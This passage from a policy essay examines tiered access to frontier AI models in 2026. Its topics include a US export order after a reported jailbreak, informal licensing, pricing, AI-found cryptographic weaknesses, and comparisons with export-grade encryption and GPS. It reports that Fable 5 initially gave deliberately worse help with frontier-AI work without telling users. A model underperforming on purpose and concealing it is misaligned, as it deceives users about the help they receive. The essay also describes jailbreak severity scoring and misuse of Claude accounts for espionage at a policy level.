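| Criterion | Low score | High score |
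|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Anthropic would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

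The scale would make reports easier to compare, and its last two criteria rightly separate a laboratory finding from something criminals can use immediately. But the first criterion, capability gain, assumes Anthropic's side of the argument. The Amazon bypass would score low on it because Haiku could match the bypass, while an official who objects to the ability itself would see no reason for a low score. The proposal also did not say what score should lead a government to restrict a model, which was the question in June.

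### Rival accounts of the motive

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. He gave no evidence and did not explain how the models would help those agencies.

Sacks gave a fuller account the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". According to Newswav's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, Sacks found it hard to see how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could call such a jailbreak minor. His point about Anthropic's publicity was fair, but it did not show whether the Amazon researchers had gained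 access to the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and called the order a misunderstanding.

Other explanations circulated. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. Hoefer notes that this report had a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised the issue. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission.

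Many people suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute was still in court. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with earlier disputes.

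The jailbreak best explains the timing, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. The grudge may help explain why officials chose such a severe measure. It cannot be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, despite being on much better terms with that company.

### What kind of letter it was

Anthropic called the letter an "export control directive", and news reports called it an order or a ban. Before the letter's text was public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested that the Commerce Department had relied on its power to stop exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

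The published text shows that the order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. It was based on a different rule, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also discussed it as an is-informed letter when members of Congress questioned him in July.

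The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires, and broader public rules often follow. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler confirmed that this letter had not gone through review by other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

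The letter also cited a law that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that they said this law requires. They asked 12 questions in all, including whether other public models had the same abilities and what would persuade the department to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

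### What Anthropic was supposed to be exporting

When Netscape sold its browser abroad, a copy of the program left the country. Fable 5 is hosted, so only requests and answers cross the border. Lawyers have suggested three things that could count as the export:

| Possible export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone abroad who gets a copy, and foreign staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
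| Particular answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive controlled information | The letter named whole models, not answers |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The department had not treated remote use of software as an export |

The weights are the easiest case because they contain the model, so sending them abroad would clearly transfer something. Showing them to a foreign employee in California could be a deemed export, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. But this reading would have left Fable 5 running for the public. As Rozenshtein points out, it might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

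The argument for controlling a model's answers relies on the legal definition of technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If a model gives a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic may have exported technology. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not identify any particular answers or any controlled item they would help produce. Most people asked Fable 5 about other things, so this theory would justify a narrower order.

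The letter did restrict access itself. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS did not already have this power. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt.

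Foreign users inside the United States raise a further problem, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough unless it reveals the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights or code.

The government's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic had often warned. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to compiled programs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a compiled program's source code, yet the rules explicitly exclude giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of copying does not matter there, it is hard to see why it should matter for a model. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending a compiled program out of the country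 can still be an export. The stronger argument for those users is that Anthropic did not send the model anywhere.

The military intelligence rule was also an awkward basis for a worldwide order, because it applies to a list of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities gave the department some factual grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

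The department therefore had reasonably strong authority over foreign staff who handled the weights, but weak authority over the customers, who made up nearly everyone affected. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. It is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its litigation software on Fable 5. The company argued that the order exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the law on economic sanctions protects from some government restrictions. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide, much as the relaxed encryption rules of 2000 did in Bernstein's case.

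### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On the day of the partial relief for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for the delay. OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI described the arrangement as a voluntary, short-term step and said it did not want it to become the "long-term default". Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news".

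OpenAI had rated the strongest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government evidently wanted more caution than OpenAI's rules required, but it did not publish the standard it used. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch.

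The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these episodes amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration on most subjects, but some people on the right agree. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued that the US had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The Foundation for American Innovation essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that the June executive order set up involuntary approval in practice, as the essayist had predicted when Trump signed the order.

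The order's promise not to authorise licensing offered less protection than it seemed to, because it covered only the section on frontier models and another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later without technically breaking the promise. In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. After hearing this and watching Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, developers will find it hard to treat the next request as optional.

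Calling this a full licensing system would still overstate it. The government had intervened against two companies in one month, no published rule required developers to apply for a licence, and the government might never contact a developer with a less capable model. But the informal system also lacked the criteria, deadline and right of appeal that usually come with a formal licence.

Many critics of the June order support some government power to block a model. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks everyone else must bear. In an essay shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for such a power, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's benchmark is a good foundation for mandatory review,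 because the government would at least be measuring whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. These arguments are persuasive for models that could cause very large-scale harm, since a company under pressure to release will tend to judge its own safeguards generously. But they do not justify restricting a model by private letter. Kessler told Congress that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier model releases, and pointed to the June executive order as the current framework.

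### The allies' reaction

According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the order cut it off within days. The partial relief of 26 June did not restore EU access, because it covered only American organisations. At the G7 summit in France that month, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models.

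CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, says other countries can build either on American models that they might lose at any time, or on domestic and open-weight models, many of them Chinese, that are less capable and carry their own risks.

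In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI expects the order to strengthen demands for European AI. It points to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and to a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to build a national frontier model. Projects this large cannot have begun in response to an 18-day shutdown, but their supporters now have a concrete example of what worries them. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring real independence.

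### The framework and the bills by December

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The threshold for a covered model is classified. Journalists obtained Lutnick's letters, but the government did not release the evidence behind the June order. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand documents from a developer or evaluate its models.

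The secrecy matters most for the choice of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under a secret framework the excluded party might not find out.

The administration was no more open by the autumn. In October, a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the arrangement amounted to licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

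Members of Congress had by then begun to propose alternatives. In the summer, Center for American Progress had welcomed the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts, and urged Congress to combine a temporary power to restrict models with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require of developers:

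- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

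Schiff's bill comes closest to writing the informal system into law because it would require developers to get the government's permission for each release. The June executive order said it was not authorising this kind of mandatory approval.

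## Access set by price, contract and employment

The export order kept customers from using Fable 5 for 18 days. Before and after that, their access depended on what they could pay, their employer's contract, and how much computing capacity Anthropic had to spare.

### Price and capacity

Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Quartz. In June, Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That was still about twice the price of Opus 4.8. Anthropic lowered the price to $8 and $40 with the November models, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

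An AI agent that works for hours on a program keeps rereading files and its own earlier steps, so it usually takes in many more tokens than it writes. Suppose a long task uses 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens. At Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the task costs $187.50.

Some tasks are much larger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The last column of the table shows what the same number of tokens would cost at later prices.

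| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Task with 5 million input and 500,000 output tokens | The HAWK project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $25 and $125 | $187.50 | $100,000 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 | $75 | $40,000 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $60 | $32,000 |
| The 5.2 models in fast mode | $16 and $80 | $120 | $64,000 |

These sums exclude the discount for rereading text that Anthropic has already stored, and they assume each model needs the same number of tokens. Newer models may need fewer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that typical work would cost 25% less than with Fable 5, although the basic price per token had not changed.

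Fable and Mythos cost the same, so a customer cannot get the reduced safeguards by paying more. Price still affects who can use the models for large projects. An independent researcher would struggle to find $32,000 for one attempt at a cipher, while a bank or an intelligence agency could easily afford it. Paying extra for fast mode could also shorten a 60-hour project to 24 hours at best.

Subscribers to Anthropic's apps pay a monthly fee instead of a price per token, and Anthropic had trouble deciding whether that fee should cover Fable 5. It included the model at launch but planned to charge for it from 23 June through usage credits, which customers buy on top of their subscription. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic would delay this change if it had the capacity, and eventually intended to include Fable 5 in subscriptions permanently.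 The export order interrupted the plan, and a week after the model came back, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that subscriptions would stop covering it on 8 July.

Anthropic then extended the free access several times, according to *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026). From 20 July, it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans, at about half the usual usage limits. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to buy credits, but received a one-time $100 credit, enough for one task like the $75 example above. Anthropic attributed the changes to unexpectedly high demand, which is believable because a company trying to keep a dangerous model from the public would hardly have offered it free to so many people first.

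### Data retention and large customers

Anthropic also required 30-day data retention for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which some businesses could not easily accept. Banks, hospitals and other regulated companies often negotiate zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the rule overrode these agreements, even for customers who reached the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised to log any access by its staff, not to train on the data, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Ordinary subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

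The rule was a safety measure, but it burdened customers with strict privacy duties. In September, Anthropic offered them an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check the records for misuse, and any alert goes to the customer's security team rather than to Anthropic's staff. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

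This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, provided that someone at the company reads the alerts. Small companies may have nobody to deal with them, so the arrangement suits large companies better. It is much weaker if the company itself is the attacker, which gives Anthropic a good reason to check which organisations are eligible.

Anthropic warns in *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* that applying does not guarantee access, and OpenAI warns that no purchase guarantees approval for Daybreak. Businesses that want a limited-availability model from Anthropic must ask their account team there. A large customer probably knows whom to call, but someone who signed up with a credit card may not.

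### Exclusions by identity, ownership and competition

Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through the API. When it introduced the check, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Such a limit makes it harder for someone whose account OpenAI has closed to come back repeatedly under new names, though OpenAI learns little from the check about how an organisation will use the model.

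Anthropic does not sell its models in China and some other countries. In September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies more than 50% owned by businesses based there, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company could no longer get Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that governments could force such companies to share data or help their intelligence services, and that the companies could use distillation to build competing models. Unlike this ownership rule, the June export order was based on each user's nationality.

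The safeguard against helping people build frontier AI models was harder to separate from Anthropic's commercial interests. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how Fable 5 at first deliberately gave worse help with such work without telling the user. Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". After Anthropic switched to its usual fallback, the newsletter still objected, comparing the restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing software. The comparison is a little unfair, because Windows cannot do much of a competitor's research, but a company that sells AI models is badly placed to judge which of its rivals are dangerous.

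Selected firms also got the strongest models early. JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike were among the first to receive Mythos Preview, along with the large technology companies. JPMorgan could start looking for flaws in its systems in April, but banks that Anthropic had not chosen had no general way to apply for a Mythos model until October. Early access also created security risks. Quartz reports that the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview got in through a supplier's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. Each organisation that receives a restricted model may bring in contractors whom the developer has not vetted.

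### Government versions

Some models are reserved for governments. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that only people working in classified environments can use. Anthropic said these models refused less often when given classified information and had gone through the same safety tests as its other models. An intelligence analyst needs a model that will summarise a secret report, and a public model might refuse. But Anthropic did not publish the refusal rates, and outsiders cannot test a model that runs on classified networks.

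A government version does not necessarily have looser safeguards. The main difference with OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, was that agencies could host it in their own Microsoft cloud. The US government was also among the first users of Mythos 5, according to Forrester.

Contracts can restrict how a government uses a model even when the model would comply with a request. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about such terms. A list of what a government model refuses to do would therefore omit some of its safeguards, and the public usually sees neither the list nor the contract.

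### Models that only staff can use

A developer's staff can use each new model before anyone else can. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, its own staff had the model for nearly four weeks.

The government can prolong this period. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he does not name. The people who built a model presumably still have access to it when officials block its release, so a restriction meant to keep an ability from spreading can leave it with a few hundred employees of one company.

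Developers publish much less about the safeguards on these internal models than about those on their products. Staff need some freedom to run dangerous tests, because they cannot find out what a model can do if it refuses them all. The clearest recent evidence of what staff can do with that freedom comes from cryptography.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake would not remove them. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. These standards rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand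 quantum computers, which could eventually break older public-key methods such as RSA.

The companies did not name the affected systems. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Their own employees will therefore lose some of the freedom that led to the findings.

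According to VandeHei, the labs had been discussing their progress privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had agreed. A day later, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two anonymous sources who said all three had. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

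Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see any significant finding first, and commercial users would face limits on using AI to search for weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would divide a laboratory's own staff into tiers of access and would probably exclude many foreign researchers, because the US government normally grants them only to citizens. Seeing findings first would help the NSA warn the public, but the agency also breaks codes and might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret.

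OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that government officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed with slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when the owners of vulnerable systems need time to repair them, but distinguishes delaying publication of a discovery from not looking for one. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give everyone less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. If American researchers stop, an adversary may find the same weakness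 without anyone warning its victims.

Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on whose products people buy. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement. That would be awkward if both had already paused their research at the NSA's request.

Her case is strongest for new cryptography. Anthropic's attack on HAWK did not endanger any system in use, so the company could publish it and spare future users a weak signature method. On 30 November, Anthropic also published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser notes that one result, a quantum attack on certain lattices, would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use. Cryptographers can account for such results when choosing key sizes. If a pause covered this work, companies would move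 to new standards that fewer people had tried to break.

The case is weaker for old ciphers that the NSA has already told people to replace. A more efficient attack on one of them might persuade companies to hurry, but it would not change that advice, and anyone who stole the attack could use it at once. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A pause limited to the old ciphers could give other organisations time to switch too, as long as no one else finds the same weaknesses first.

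## Where AI tiers resemble export-grade encryption and where they differ

People compared AI with encryption before access tiers for AI existed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that both are algorithms rather than physical objects, run on general-purpose computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It suggested that governments might adopt similar controls, and cited the export rules on encryption as an example of regulation that had gone badly.

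The June 2026 export order revived the comparison with export-grade encryption. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, published a sponsored article arguing that the US government "lost" its fight over encryption because export controls cannot contain mathematics that researchers have already published. *The Crypto Wars Are Back This Time Over AI Models*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, adds that such rules mostly restrict people who obey them, since attackers do not apply for export licences. Weeraman (2026) likewise writes in *Because We Can* that the encryption controls restricted only American vendors and their overseas customers.

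These writers are too sure that the old controls achieved nothing. Diffie and Landau concluded that the controls kept encryption from spreading widely for decades. If so, controls on AI might also slow ordinary users much more than determined attackers. Slowing ordinary users suited an agency that wanted to read most of the world's messages, but it would be a poor result for a rule meant to stop attackers.

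Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) has the title closest to the language of the 1990s rules, but it discusses Cold War trade controls and arms exports rather than encryption. It predicts that different countries will get different versions of the same American AI systems, and points out that a provider can keep changing what a hosted model does, whereas a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered. It therefore calls for clear rules on which capabilities allies get, when Washington can restrict them, and what protects allies from sudden withdrawal. So far, developers have based access on users' profession and organisation much more than on their country. The closest case to the predicted system was the partial relief of 26 June, which restored Mythos 5 only to listed American organisations.

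Gretzinger, in *The Chip, Not the Code*, rejects the parallel with encryption. A restriction is enforceable if only a few organisations can produce the technology, using inputs from even fewer suppliers, and Gretzinger argues that frontier AI, unlike most technologies, meets this test. History partly supports this view. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that the Western controls on high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc worked, and those controls covered machines and blueprints. But Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that controls on software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical goods. A frontier model belongs partly to each group, because it is a file but training it takes a data centre full of scarce chips.

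People also draw opposite legal lessons from the 1990s. The EFF, which fought the encryption rules in court, argues that limits on access to AI raise the same free speech concerns. Hoefer writes that the debates after those lawsuits established that governments can control intangible code. The cases don't firmly support either side, since the courts never gave a final ruling on the export rules. The cases also concerned source code, which programmers read, while nobody reads a model's weights to learn the developer's ideas.

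### The two cases side by side

| | Export-grade encryption | Tiers of hosted AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the tier weakens | The keys that protect a user's messages | The help a model gives with certain tasks |
| Who is exposed | Users of weak software, and anyone who connects to them | Defenders without the stronger tools, and people who depend on them |
| Do users hold a copy? | Yes | No |
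| Revocation and repair | Each user or server operator has to update | The provider can change the tier for everyone within a day |
| Disclosure | Open for browsers, hidden in GPRS and TETRA | Usually announced, though some government criteria are secret |
| Who decides | The US government | The developer, sometimes under government pressure |
| Substitutes | Free programs and foreign products, often just as strong | Rival hosted models, and open-weight models that are somewhat weaker |

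Some limits were disclosed and others hidden, both in export-grade encryption and in AI tiers. Fable 5's limits on help with building frontier AI models were unannounced, which made them closer to TETRA's hidden 32-bit key than to Netscape's openly stated 40-bit key. But they lasted only two days, whereas it took more than 20 years for someone outside to extract TETRA's cipher.

### Weaker protection and withheld capability

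The export rules made people who used export-grade encryption easier to attack, since anyone with enough computing power could read a 40-bit connection. When a request to Fable 5 goes to a weaker model, the user gets a worse answer, but the fallback does not expose the user's computer to attack.

Strong encryption also favours the defender in a way that AI does not. Longer keys help defenders more than attackers, according to *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026), a summary of an essay by Bruce Schneier. Criminals can hide behind strong encryption, but it does not help them break into anyone else's system. Schneier contrasts encryption with computer security as a whole, an arms race in which the advantage can shift overnight. An AI model that writes exploits is part of that arms race, and no mathematical property guarantees that defenders will gain more from it than attackers. The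 argument for letting everyone have 128-bit keys therefore does not show that everyone should have Mythos without safeguards.

The usual reply is that defenders without the best model are less protected too. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that defenders have been losing for years and that attackers already break into most networks they choose, so better tools for everyone would mainly help the defence. Saxe points out that AI has not yet produced the surge in successful attacks one would expect if attackers had been short of new flaws to exploit. Saxe also expects the most useful defensive systems to come from a wide range of people, including students and open-source programmers, whom a locked-down model would exclude.

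The absence of a surge is weaker evidence than Saxe suggests, because developers were withholding or restricting the strongest models for part of that time. Saxe also says that defenders already know of far more problems than they can fix. As with Project Glasswing's backlog, finding more flaws will not help them much until AI agents can also fix them, which Saxe hopes they eventually will.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply the reply to whole countries. A country falls behind if another government's export decision cuts its defenders off from frontier models while its adversaries keep using them. But they accept that basic failings still cause most successful intrusions, and that much defensive work, such as sorting logs and prioritizing patches, does not need a frontier model. The reply is right, then, but the harm is less direct than with a 40-bit key, because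 it depends on what attackers can get and on whether the defender could have used the stronger model well.

Privileged access can also protect people who do not have it. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, and every Firefox user benefited. Strong encryption could not protect people who lacked it, because both ends of a connection had to support it. A company with its own unusual software gains much less from other people's repairs, so it has a stronger case that the tiers leave it exposed.

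### Weak modes that outlive their reason

The failures of 2015 and 2016 happened because servers kept accepting export ciphers long after the limits on key length had ended. In AI, the nearest counterpart is an old model or setting that stays in use after a better one exists. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber is still the default for programs that request the latest Daybreak Red model, and most applications still use Opus 4.8 as Fable 5.2's fallback for cybersecurity.

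Neither arrangement has caused a publicly known security failure, but the tiers are less than a year old, so this is weak evidence that they never will. The better reason for optimism is that OpenAI can retire a model for every customer at once, whereas nobody could switch off export ciphers on other people's servers. The provider of a hosted model also has less reason than a web server's operator to stay compatible with old software outside its control.

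Fallback to a weaker model could allow a kind of downgrade attack. An attacker who made a defender's harmless request look dangerous might cause the provider to pass it to the weaker model, just as a man in the middle made a browser use a weaker key. This risk is hypothetical, but it gives providers a reason to tell both security products and their users when a fallback has happened.

Hosting a model also doesn't let the provider undo everything that happens while a tier is in place. If a programmer checks code with a weaker model that misses a flaw, the flaw remains after the provider lifts the restriction.

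Satellite navigation is a closer precedent for a weak mode under central control. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, a policy called Selective Availability. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) reports that civilian receivers were accurate to about 101 metres horizontally, while authorised users got about 16. The paper compares this policy with Fable's fallback, since both degrade the public version and leave the underlying capability intact. The government removed the errors worldwide at midnight, and users did not have to update anything.

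By then engineers had found ways to cancel most of the errors the Pentagon added on purpose, partly with federal money. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a system to correct them. The encryption on the separate military signal held up much better. If AI follows the same pattern, withholding a model will work better than putting safeguards around a public one.

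Porteous and Kaplan still think Selective Availability was useful, because it gave the military time to develop local jamming, a way to deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it everywhere. For AI they recommend a similar move to identity checks, monitoring and refusing service to known bad actors. They acknowledge that one government controlled GPS, while more than a dozen AI laboratories are not far behind the leaders.

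Woodward and Rogoyski write that the possibility of losing the GPS signal was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The ability to switch a service off centrally prevents leftover weak modes, but it also gives other countries a reason to stop relying on the service.

### Thresholds that age

Key lengths aged as computers got faster, and some AI rules have a threshold that can age too, the amount of computing used to train a model. The Diffusion Rule set it at 10^26 operations for the weights of closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, the computing needed after m months to match a model that was just at the threshold is:

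C = 10^26 / 2^(m/8)

After two years, C is 1.25 × 10^25, so a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing and stay well below the limit. By comparison, Blaze and colleagues expected in 1996 that computing speeds would double every 18 months, which would make a key only about 2.5 times easier to break over two years.

The Diffusion Rule never took full effect, so nobody saw its threshold fail in practice. The European Union's AI Act sets a similar threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that smaller open-weight models can fall below this threshold, even though people can run them on ordinary hardware and modify them.

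A restriction based on a model's ability becomes less effective as other models catch up. The June order is the best-documented case. Even Anthropic's Haiku model could match the exploit demonstration that led to it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 as a sign that open models may trail the leading closed ones by quarters rather than years.

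An outdated key length left users with too little protection, whereas an outdated AI restriction leaves legitimate users with worse tools than attackers can get elsewhere. A company can easily correct an outdated restriction on a model it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks in August. But someone still has to notice that a threshold is out of date, and outsiders cannot do that for the US government's threshold because it is classified.

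### Sorting users by nationality

This is the best-supported of the three lessons, because sorting the public by nationality failed both times. Most Americans ended up with the browser with weak encryption in the 1990s, and the June 2026 order shut out everyone.

Central hosting let Anthropic carry out the order quickly, but it did not let the company identify its users. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that a provider might need to know a user's nationality and location, because the same technical information could require no licence for a Canadian in Canada, raise a deemed export problem for a South African in the United States, and be completely off limits to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their location and identity. Woodward and Rogoyski point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that ran an espionage campaign through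 ordinary Claude accounts in 2025.

Sorting users works better where someone already knows them. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt technology control plans, which universities and defence companies use to manage foreign employees' access to controlled information. The plans combine staff screening, training, audits and records of who used what. Identity checks could eventually extend sorting to the public, and the ISACA article reports that, days after the order, Anthropic changed its privacy terms so that it could request proof of identity. A second order might therefore be easier to apply without a complete shutdown, but this would require collecting identity documents from a very large number of people who have done nothing suspicious.

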